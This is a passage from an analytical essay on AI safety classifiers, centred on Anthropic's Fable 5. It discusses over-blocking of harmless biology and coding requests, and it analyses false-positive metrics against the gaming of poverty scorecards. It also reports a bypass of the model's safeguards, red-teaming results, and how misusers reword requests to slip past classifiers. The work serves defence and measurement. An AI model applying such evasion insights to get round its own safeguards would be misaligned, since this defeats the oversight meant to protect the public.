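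Complaints followed within a day. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The loudest protests concerned a different safeguard, which covertly weakened Fable's answers about frontier AI development. Anthropic had estimated that this safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised and made it visible, warning that users might see more false positives while the classifiers were being refined. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to calibrate, because users can't report false alarms they don't notice.

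On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The post gives no figure for this increase. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier inconvenienced programmers to prevent something that other models already made possible. Access resumed on 1 July.

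The biology classifier took longer. Over several weeks, staff rewrote its rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In a post dated 7 August, Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks (cases where the weaker model takes over) had dropped by about 85% across its products in testing. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, symptoms and biology coursework much more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes the problems users had in the meantime, including sessions that stopped in the middle of a task.

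The fix came about eight weeks after launch, whereas large poverty programmes typically take five to eight years to reassess households. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the new classifier went live on the company's own apps and platform on 6 August, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. Until those services received it, a medical student's question could get a different answer depending on which company provided the access.

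### The safety margin

Many of these false alarms were deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Anthropic has published a list of the cybersecurity uses its classifiers should and should not block. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, which is legitimate when the system's owner has authorised it. As a safety margin, they also block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They are not supposed to block benign work, such as debugging or installing patches, but Anthropic expects them to block some of it.

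A wide margin is compatible with perfectly calibrated scores. Suppose a wrongly blocked request costs B, a missed harmful one costs M, and a request has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is worthwhile when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · B, which means when

p > B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block every request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The threshold is then where the company wants it, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 requests right at the threshold are harmless.

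If Anthropic meant to reroute 30% of harmless biology questions and rerouted 60%, its threshold was miscalibrated. If it meant to reroute 60%, a biologist can still object to the policy, but recalibration won't help. The launch announcement gives no intended rate for harmless biology questions, so outsiders can't tell which complaints are about calibration and which are about policy. Most of the biology complaints were probably about policy, since the company had said it would reroute most biology questions. The coding complaints look more like real errors, because debugging was on the list of things to allow.

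Anthropic uses "false positive" inconsistently. In the redeployment post, the term includes harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, it means "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under the second definition, a company could reduce its false positives without unblocking any requests, by declaring that it meant to block them.

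The margin is also meant to protect against some attempts to get past the classifier. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer may unlock only material inside the margin. Narrowing the margin therefore weakens this protection, even if every request in it today is harmless.

### Moving a threshold and retraining a classifier

An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or just a more lenient threshold. These invented figures show the difference:

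| Classifier | Harmless biology requests rerouted | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60% | 99% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 9% | 80% |
| Retrained classifier | 9% | 99% |

Harmless users would have the same experience with the higher threshold as with the retrained classifier, but the higher threshold misses 20 times as many harmful requests. Anthropic describes its update as retraining and says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement doesn't give detection rates from before and after the update, which would show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests.

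At the same time, there was a third change, a concept shift that Anthropic chose to make. It rewrote the rules to move many ordinary biology questions from "block" to "allow". The launch rules had covered nearly the whole subject, so a classifier that followed them would flag even coursework. The new rules therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

The 85% figure has also changed meaning. In August it described the drop in all biology fallbacks across the company's products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about virology and drug design still fall back, so the August claim can hold only if they made up at most about 15% of the original fallbacks, assuming the mix of requests stayed the same. The September claim could hold with a much smaller overall drop.

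Fable 5.1 also brought a new cybersecurity classifier, and its headline figure has a similar problem. The announcement describes the improvement first as a 60% reduction in false positives, then as an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from allowing the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already could. This change is sensible because people with the source code are more often defenders, but it would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had not become more accurate.

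The system card is more informative because it also reports on detection. The classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It still expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more interventions than with Opus 5. This suggests that discrimination improved somewhat, in addition to the change in rules. But because the classifiers caught everything in the test, it is too easy to show whether detection has slipped on harder cases.

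The arrangement has continued. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards, the stricter for the public and the looser for vetted organisations. Comparing the two versions gives a simple measure of how much the safeguards lower performance on legitimate work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to the safeguards. The standard error on that benchmark was around four points for earlier models, so the true reduction could easily be zero or a few points. The previous pair had a larger gap on a coding benchmark, at 55.8% against 60.9%.

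### From 0.38% to 0.05% of production traffic

Constitutional Classifiers, the older system on which the Fable safeguards build, have a longer numerical record. They target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation refused 0.38% of production traffic. The second ran in a shadow deployment, scoring a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 without affecting what users received. It would have refused 0.05% of that traffic, an 87% lower rate.

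Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries, while *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, counts every query that the system would have refused. The paper's figure is therefore an upper limit on the false-positive rate, apart from rounding, and the true rate was lower if some of the flagged queries were real attempts to build weapons.

The 87% drop overstates what the new design achieved. The 0.38% comes from an earlier study, with a different model and different traffic. The researchers also built their own version of the old design and reported its refusal rate alongside those of three newer systems:

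| System | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Computing cost, old design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 28 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt version. The final system refuses more than the one before it, and its main advantage is that it costs about an eighth as much to run. Most of the improvement from 0.38% apparently came from changes in the models, data, thresholds or traffic that preceded the paper's new ideas. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

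The same table contains a rare check on how well a threshold transfers to live traffic. The researchers set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat, but in production the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038%. The same setting on public data therefore led to refusal rates that differed by about a factor of two in use. Fewer refusals are better for users, but the company could have lowered its thresholds and caught more attacks within the limit it had set itself. Tehabsim and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction when they set thresholds on curated prompts.

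### Low averages and high rates for biologists

A rate of 0.05% over all traffic is an average of people who never mention a pathogen and people who do so all day. Suppose a company receives a million harmless requests, and 1% of them come from biologists:

| Group | Harmless requests | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 99 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 499 | 0.05% |

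The biologists' rate is 80 times the average. A biologist who sends 50 requests a week would have about two refused, while the company could truthfully report that it refuses one harmless request in 2,000. If the biologists' rate doubled to 8%, the average would rise only from 0.05% to 0.09%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Fable 5 fell back in roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, because few sessions involve biology or cybersecurity. Benchmark questions are harder and more technical than ordinary ones, so the Vals AI rate can't be applied directly to working biologists, but their rate at launch must still have been high.

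Anthropic's 5% figure was the share of all sessions with at least one fallback, whether or not the request was harmless, so it was not a false-positive rate. In SecurityBrief US, a security practitioner who had tested the model described it as "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and said that legitimate security prompts set off the safeguards significantly more often. Even common terms such as CVE, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, frequently caused a fallback. The practitioner was comparing the rate in one profession with a figure for the whole user base.

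The fallback rate is much higher when counted by session than by request. If each request had a 0.1% chance of setting off a classifier, independently of the others, a session of 50 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one fallback. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a flagged request stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again when the user switches back to Fable. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent that opens hundreds of documents can set off a classifier with text that its user never saw. If a company moves its users from short chats to long agent sessions, its fallback rate per session could rise even if the classifier and the users' intentions stay the same.

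The type of classifier also matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than two ordinary classifiers did when all three were set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The paper gives no figure for the difference. Classifiers with the same average refusal rate can therefore differ in how often they flag harmless scientific requests, and a team that compared only the averages would not notice.

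### Separate settings for verified users

Anthropic treats these professions as a separate population. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers a version of Claude with looser biology safeguards and leaves the other safeguards in place. The Cyber Verification Program does the same for security teams. An Anthropic report from before Fable describes exempting some users from the classifiers after staff manually checked that their organisation was legitimate, complied with the company's policies and kept its information secure. The security check matters because anyone who stole a researcher's password would also get the researcher's permissions.

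Probability theory supports separate settings for verified users and the public for two reasons. First, misuse should be rarer among people who have passed the checks, so the same request is less likely to be harmful when one of them sends it. If vetting makes misuse 100 times rarer and nothing else changes, a request with a 0.5% chance of being harmful from the public has a 0.005% chance from a verified user. With a cut-off of 0.01%, the company should block the first and allow the second. Second, biologists' harmless requests look more dangerous than other people's, so a threshold that blocks hardly any of the public's requests blocks many of theirs.

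Pakistan did something similar when it raised the eligibility cut-off for one province, though a province is easier to verify than a profession. Checks on organisations also don't suit independent researchers or students. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States, so a biologist in Nairobi doing the same work as one in Boston would still have faced the public's threshold. Verification may well widen the gap between the two groups' false-positive rates, because the rate falls sharply for people who get access and stays the same for those who don't.

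Verification can also make the public classifier look better than it is. In the worked example, suppose half of the biologists get verified access and their 5,000 requests leave the public system. That system now refuses 299 of 995,000 harmless requests, or 0.03%. Its refusal rate has dropped by 40%, but it still refuses 4% of the remaining biologists' requests. To tell whether the classifier has improved, the company has to compare refusal rates within the same group of users over time.

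### Misses, complaints and published error rates

A company can see from live traffic how often its classifier fires, but not how many harmful requests got through, so it has to rely on tests to measure detection. The vulnerability rates in the table above come from red-teaming, in which people attack a system for a reward, and are based on very few successful attacks. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and one in 198,000 queries to the final design. If the final design had been no better than the old one, they would have found about four on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounties and some of the questions also changed between the tests. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that robustness improved while refusals fell.

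Samples of real traffic have a different weakness if a classifier helps select them. To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks people looking for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had selected and used a language model to grade the cases. This is a reasonable way to find enough examples of something uncommon, but the sample excludes any request the probes missed. Those requests are the most likely to get past a safeguard that uses a probe as its first stage.

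Complaints also overrepresent one kind of error. A biologist whose question gets rerouted can press the feedback button, but a misuser who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it. A company that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them. Poverty programmes face the same pressure, though there the complaints come from false negatives rather than false positives. Families the scorecard wrongly left out complain, while those who receive aid by mistake rarely ask for a correction. In both fields, someone has to look for the people who were mistakenly let through, because complaints rarely reveal them.

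Even a company that has measured its classifiers' error rates may publish only how they rank. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before the model produces any output only when its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers caught them. According to its help page, these classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The cybersecurity classifier is not on the list, so its rate must be higher, but the page gives no numbers. A user deciding whether to rely on the model for security work would want to know whether that rate is 1% or 20%.

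Comparisons between companies are even harder. OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, but according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, which allows about 99% of what it receives. The share that OpenAI's first stage sends on would mostly measure how many people ask about sensitive topics.

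The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language, whereas AI companies' refusal rates lack this kind of subgroup reporting. But the law lets platforms calculate error rates in very different ways. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts, users appeal against 2,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 1,000. Its error rate is 1% as a share of removals, or 50% as a share of appeals. Neither is a false-positive rate, because both denominators leave out the harmless posts that stayed up, and neither counts the harmful posts that the system missed.

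Appeals also distort comparisons between languages. If Maltese speakers appeal half as often as German speakers because the form is confusing in Maltese, the classifier will seem to make mistakes about half as often in Maltese. For a fair comparison, the platform would need native speakers to review a random sample of removed posts in each language, whether or not anyone had appealed.

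## Field evidence on gaming by the people scored

People can respond to an unwelcome decision by appealing it or by changing the information behind the score. Poverty programmes have records of people changing this information on a large scale, sometimes with help from the officials who ran the survey.

### Colombia's drop at 47 points

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing households for a national register of the poor, the SISBEN. A formula converted the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and scoring software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed its own data. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

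*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) uses the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities, roughly 40% of all Colombians. From 1998, the number of families dropped sharply just above a score of 47, and the drop grew over the following years.

This finding comes from a density test. If nobody interferes, the number of families should change gradually from one score to the next, because nothing about poverty changes abruptly at a score of 47. Suppose 10,000 families score 45, 10,100 score 46 and 10,200 score 47. About 10,300 should score 48, so a count of 7,000 would be suspicious. The analyst fits one smooth curve to the counts below the cut-off and another to those above it, then tests whether the gap between the curves at the cut-off is larger than chance would produce.

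Camacho and Conover checked whether the gap had causes other than cheating. They counted the possible combinations of answers, about 16 billion, and found that the formula did not make scores just under 47 more likely. A recession in 1999 made many families poorer, but household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed smooth score distributions. Municipalities had not shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods either.

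Other details in the records suggest that officials moved the families below the cut-off, which the density test can't show. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the stored answers, they mostly got the recorded scores, so the cheats had usually changed the answers from which the software calculated the scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them fell below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a representative survey.

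A density test would not have detected those 45,000 people, because it only detects people who cheat just enough to qualify, and 31 is far from the cut-off.

The likely motive was votes. In the six months before mayoral elections, but not at other times, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous election had been closer. Before officials had the formula, many residents believed an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities carried out extra interviews before elections instead. In the published version of the study, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the earlier pattern strategic and the later one corrupt.

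By their rough estimate, the scores of three million people were changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of those people may have been poor families whom the formula had missed, so not all of that money was necessarily wasted. The formula's release was a single national event, and other things changed around 1998, but it is hard to think of another change that would produce a drop at exactly 47.

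### Georgian families and their livestock

In Georgia, households manipulated their own welfare scores. The country's Targeted Social Assistance programme pays families less cash as their score rises, in steps, with an especially large drop above 65,000 points. A family that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new assessment after a year. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, compared families' first and final scores. The first scores were distributed smoothly across every cut-off, but the final ones bunched just below 65,000. The share of families asking for a new assessment jumped from about 10% to 30% at that cut-off, while the share that the agency reassessed on its own initiative didn't jump.

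A request for a new assessment doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Every score contains some random error, and families just above the cut-off have a reason to try again, while those just below it have a reason not to. Honest reassessments would therefore move some families below the cut-off and hardly any above it, which could make scores bunch just below it even if nobody lied.

The better evidence is that the share of families reporting livestock fell much more between the two interviews among those that had asked for the second interview than among those the agency had chosen to reassess. Their land and the quality of their houses, which are harder to hide, stayed the same. Some may have sold their animals instead of hiding them, but either way they changed the traits that were easiest to change.

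These families had a total income of around $100 a month, and those who responded to the cut-off tended to be poorer than the others. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that the cost was at least 25% of the programme's initial spending on the households they studied.

Colombia could reduce gaming by keeping the formula from its officials and checking data entry. A secret formula would have helped much less in Georgia, where a family only had to guess that owning fewer cows would lower its score.

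### Strategic classification

A simple model explains why the livestock disappeared and the land didn't. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of traits, a higher score is better for the person, and each extra point is worth one unit to them. Changing trait j by an amount Δⱼ costs ½cⱼΔⱼ², so small changes are cheap and large ones are expensive. The person chooses the changes that maximise

Σⱼ (wⱼΔⱼ − ½cⱼΔⱼ²)

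where wⱼ is the weight on trait j. The best choice is Δⱼ = wⱼ/cⱼ, which inflates the score by Σⱼ wⱼ²/cⱼ.

With weights of 3 and 1 and costs of 2 and 10, the person changes the first trait by 1.5 and the second by 0.1. The score rises by 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 4.6 points. Someone with twice the costs gains 2.3 points.

If everyone had the same costs, every score would rise by 4.6, and the agency could undo the damage by moving the threshold up by 4.6. Unequal costs change the order of the scores:

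| Person | Honest score | Costs | Score after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 and 10 | 54.6 |
| B | 52 | 4 and 20 | 54.3 |

B should rank above A, but any threshold that selects B now also selects A, so the agency would have to change the weights. Inflation grows with the square of the weight, so halving the first weight to 1.5 shrinks the difference in inflation between A and B from 2.3 points to about 0.6. The score would then be less accurate for people who don't game it.

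Real programmes often give the full benefit to people on one side of a cut-off and nothing to those on the other. In this model, the minimum cost of gaining g points is then g²/9.2, or g²/4.6 for someone with doubled costs. If eligibility is worth 10 units, the first person will make up a shortfall of up to 9.6 points and the second up to 6.8. Neither has any reason to go past the cut-off, so their scores cluster just on the eligible side.

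Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. The decision-maker announces a rule, people respond to it, and the aim is to find the rule that works best after they have responded. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Certain kinds of cost make the problem manageable, including the quadratic costs above when the rule is linear. An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), notes that this early theory assumed costs were known and equal for everyone. Researchers therefore had to measure how costs differ between people, because unequal costs cause the lasting damage.

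### Paying people to game a formula in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment on gaming with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated those of Kenya's popular digital lenders, which base loan amounts on how applicants use their phones. It recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's calls, texts, movements and app use, and paid rewards by mobile money every week.

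In the first phase, participants had some weeks with no incentives and others in which the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. From the responses, the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. The estimated difficulty was about 14 times as high for making calls as for sending texts. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The researchers also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to such payments, and the difficulties implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones.

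In the second phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Each offer used either a standard formula, fitted to ordinary phone use, or a "strategy-robust" one, which allowed for the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour, roughly as in the model above. For income, the robust formula cut the weight on outgoing texts by about three-quarters but on outgoing calls by only 13%. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator showing what they would earn for different behaviour.

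The researchers measured how far each payment was from what the person's true characteristics should have earned. These are the typical errors (root mean squared error) across all the characteristics tested:

| Formula | Kept secret | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula made its errors 23% larger. Switching from the secret standard formula to a published robust one raised errors by only 9.3%. When participants could see the formulas, the robust one's error was 11% lower than the standard one's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

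When the formula was hidden, participants seem to have been guessing how to respond. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they could see the formula. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the difference is consistent with the rise in error.

The results probably overstate the robust method's advantage somewhat. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) explain in the online appendix that they chose characteristics partly because the two formulas differed enough to compare, which tends to favour cases that are sensitive to gaming. The formulas were also weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The estimates have also changed between drafts. In the 2023 version, the loss from publishing was 17% for the standard formula and 6% for the robust one. The direction has been the same throughout,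 so it is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

### Why the Indonesian result was so mild

An experiment in Indonesia seems to contradict the Kenyan one. Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Sumarto tested whether asking about a possession in a poverty census changes how people behave. Their 2018 working paper is titled *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. Yet according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), the first public version of the Kenyan study, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to the census led people to under-report them by 16% in a later survey.

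The study's title makes sense given what economists usually mean by a distortion, a change in what people buy or do. Economists had worried that a proxy means test would act as a tax on televisions, so that families would go without one to stay eligible. Leaving a television off a form is much easier than living without it. The Indonesian families did some underreporting, but the study found little distortion in what they bought.

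Under-reporting one trait has a limited effect on a score that uses many. A television is worth 9 points on Schreiner's Myanmar scorecard. If 16% of the families there with a television hid it, each would score 9 points lower, but the decision would change only for those whose true score was less than 9 points above the cut-off.

The Kenyan participants could see the exact reward for each text, could change their behaviour with almost no effort, and received the money within a week. Indonesian households, by contrast, didn't know how much a television counted, or whether hiding it would ever bring any aid. They were closer to the Kenyan participants who didn't see the formula, and that group showed no clear tendency to game it either. The two experiments therefore agree fairly well. People game a score when they know what it rewards and can easily change that. The officials in Colombia met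 both conditions, but households in a poverty census usually meet them only in part.

### Retraining against people who respond

The usual answer to gaming is to keep the formula secret and retrain it regularly. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the population it applies to. Write D(θ) for the population that results from using rule θ. Two kinds of rule are then worth distinguishing:

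- A stable rule is the best rule for the population that it creates, so retraining on that population returns the same rule.
- An optimal rule has the lowest error of all rules when each is judged on its own population D(θ).

Here is a small example. Suppose a single trait predicts the outcome perfectly with a weight of 1 as long as nobody games it. Once the rule is in use, people inflate the trait in proportion to its weight, and some are better at this than others. If the honest trait has a variance of 1, and the ability to inflate it has a variance of v and is unrelated to the trait, retraining replaces a weight w with

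new w = 1 / (1 + v·w²)

With v = 1, retraining moves the weight from 1 to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and it eventually settles at 0.68, the stable rule. The optimal weight is 0.59, which has an average squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.32 for the stable rule. Retraining doesn't reach this weight because each round treats the current amount of gaming as fixed, even though a lower weight would reduce it.

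With v = 10, retraining never settles, and the weight ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.11. After a round with a high weight, the trait is very noisy, so the team nearly drops it. People then stop inflating it, the trait looks reliable again, and the team restores the weight.

Björkegren and colleagues found the same cycle in a three-trait simulation designed to make gaming matter a lot. The standard formula had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, its error in use still alternated between roughly 1,100 and 8,400, although the formula looked accurate on its training data every time. The robust formula had an error of 6.9. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust method after about four rounds and then got worse.

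An AI company that retrains its classifier on the latest attacks could fall into a similar loop, dropping its defences against an old kind of misuse just as misusers return to it. Björkegren and colleagues note that training on data from all earlier rounds can reduce the swings. This is a reason to keep old attacks in the training set even when nobody seems to be using them.

### Responses to AI risk classifiers

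Evidence of this quality doesn't seem to be public for AI classifiers. AI companies could supply it from their records of what each user sends after a block, but the published figures on refusals and fallbacks don't track users from one request to the next. What follows is therefore mostly inferred from the poverty evidence and the theory.

Harmless users who reword a blocked request are probably the most common case. Unlike the poverty programmes, the company wants these users to succeed, but their retries make its false-positive rate harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people each send one harmless request and the classifier blocks 50. All 50 try again, and half get through. The company has now received 1,050 requests and blocked 75, a false-positive rate of 7.1%, but only 25 people, or 2.5%, never got an answer. If the 50 had instead left for a competitor after being blocked, their requests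 would be missing from next month's traffic and the measured rate would fall.

Rewording is also easier for some people than for others. A fluent English speaker who has used chatbots for years can guess which phrase triggered the classifier and explain the context, while a student writing in a second language may give up. Two equally harmless people then face different effective thresholds, much like A and B in the table, and the company can't correct this by moving the threshold for everyone.

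Misuse that changes form after a block is more serious. It is a kind of concept shift, because some misusers now choose wording that only harmless users used to choose. The misusers who are best at disguising their requests will be the first to disappear from the company's statistics, so the attempts it still catches will increasingly come from people who are bad at hiding them. A high detection rate on those attempts is weak evidence that the classifier catches misuse in general.

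A density test on the scores would rarely reveal gaming by a small number of misusers. In Colombia, by contrast, there were millions of manipulators, and they knew the cut-off. Suppose 10,000 requests score just below an AI company's threshold and 10,000 just above. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 140. If 50 misusers changed their requests enough to move from one side to the other, the difference would change by only 100.

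The Georgian approach of following the same households over time is more promising. A company could compare accounts whose first flagged request scored just above the threshold with accounts whose request scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical except that the company blocked one of them, so the block probably caused any later difference in what they send. Reviewers would have to label a random sample of those later requests without relying on the classifier, because users may have learned to get past it.

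False claims to professional status fit the cost model best, because anyone can type that they are a nurse as easily as a real nurse can. If a classifier gave the claim much weight, many people who aren't nurses would soon start making it. Verified-access programmes try to make the claim easy for real professionals and hard for impostors, and it is informative only to the extent that they succeed.

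In Colombia, applicants had to show identity cards or birth certificates, and enumerators could see their houses. Despite these checks, officials produced false records on a large scale, because the people who handled the data had something to gain from approving more applicants. A company that lets an organisation vouch for its own staff should therefore audit the organisation as well as the individuals. No company seems to have published a count of false claims, so the size of the problem in today's programmes is unknown.

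### Secrecy and disclosure

The field evidence gives some support for keeping scoring formulas secret. The distribution of Colombian scores began to show a sharp drop at the cut-off soon after officials learned the formula, and the Kenyan formulas made larger errors when participants could see them. When Colombia started a second census of the poor in 2003, it wrote a new formula and kept it secret.

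But secrecy is hard to maintain and doesn't stop people from guessing. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that documents manipulation by individuals in that second census, despite the secret formula. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report of a fraudster who spent months working out a phone-based lender's approval rules, then took $30,000 in one day. A team that relies on secrecy may get no warning before a failure like this. If it also relies on retraining, it learns about each new trick after making a wrong decision, which may be tolerable for a small loan but not for help with a weapon.

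Secrecy also harms honest people. A family that doesn't know which answers affect its score can't notice that an official has recorded one of them wrongly. A biologist whose question is blocked without explanation can't tell whether to rephrase it, apply for verified access or complain. European data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

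A company can publish some information about its classifier and withhold the rest. The Kenyan participants had exact weights and a calculator. A list of prohibited and permitted uses reveals much less, and so does a false-positive rate for each group of users. These help honest users a great deal, and most misusers already know that their requests are against the rules. A numerical score returned with every request is closer to the Kenyan calculator, so a company has more reason to withhold it from the general public.

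It would still be unwise to rely on secrecy. The Kenyan results suggest designing a classifier as if its workings will eventually leak, by giving less weight to features that are easy to change, such as a few telltale words or an unsupported claim about one's job. In Kenya, the formula designed this way had an error only 2% higher than the standard formula's on ordinary phone use, when people had no incentive to game it.

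The researchers could also estimate, before publishing anything, how large each formula's error would be once participants could see it, but the estimate was more accurate for one formula than the other. Their model predicted an error of $4.02 for the robust formula, close to the actual $4.13. For the standard formula it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. The Kenyan percentages can't be applied to AI, because no participant could earn more than about $10 a week, whereas a determined misuser may spend months on a single goal. A company could get its own figures from a similar experiment among users it has already vetted, giving a random half of them detailed reasons for each block and comparing what the two halves send next.

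## Monitoring experiments with few or no labels

Someone has to read a request to judge whether the classifier was right about it. A company that receives millions of requests a day can do this for only a tiny fraction of them, and some companies have promised customers that nobody will read any. Researchers have therefore built monitors that need few labels or none. These monitors use the classifier's score, its verdict and sometimes its internal activity, which the company already has for every request. But most measure something other than the error rates that matter to the company.

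### Alarms on the distribution of scores

The simplest monitor compares recent scores with older ones. A team stores a set of scores from normal traffic, called the reference window, and never changes it. As requests arrive, the monitor takes the latest 100 scores, say, and measures how far their distribution is from the reference. The usual measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|

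where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. Suppose 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 65% of the latest 100 are. The gap at 0.2 is 0.25, and if no other point has a larger gap, D is 0.25. The density test that exposed cheating in Colombia looks for a jump at one known score, whereas D responds to a change anywhere in the distribution.

D is rarely zero even when nothing has changed, because 100 requests are a small sample. The monitor also recalculates D after every request, so D has many chances to be large by luck. The team therefore runs the monitor on streams of traffic that have not shifted, records the largest D in each, and sets the alarm threshold above all but a few of these values.

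In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such an alarm on four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or jailbreaks from public collections. The alarm threshold was the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 unshifted streams. The test included 800 runs across the classifiers and shifts, with different random draws and windows of 100 or 200 scores.

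All 800 shifted streams eventually set off the alarm. Leong counted a run as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift set off no alarm. By that standard, 86.8% of runs succeeded, and all the failures were false alarms. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift.

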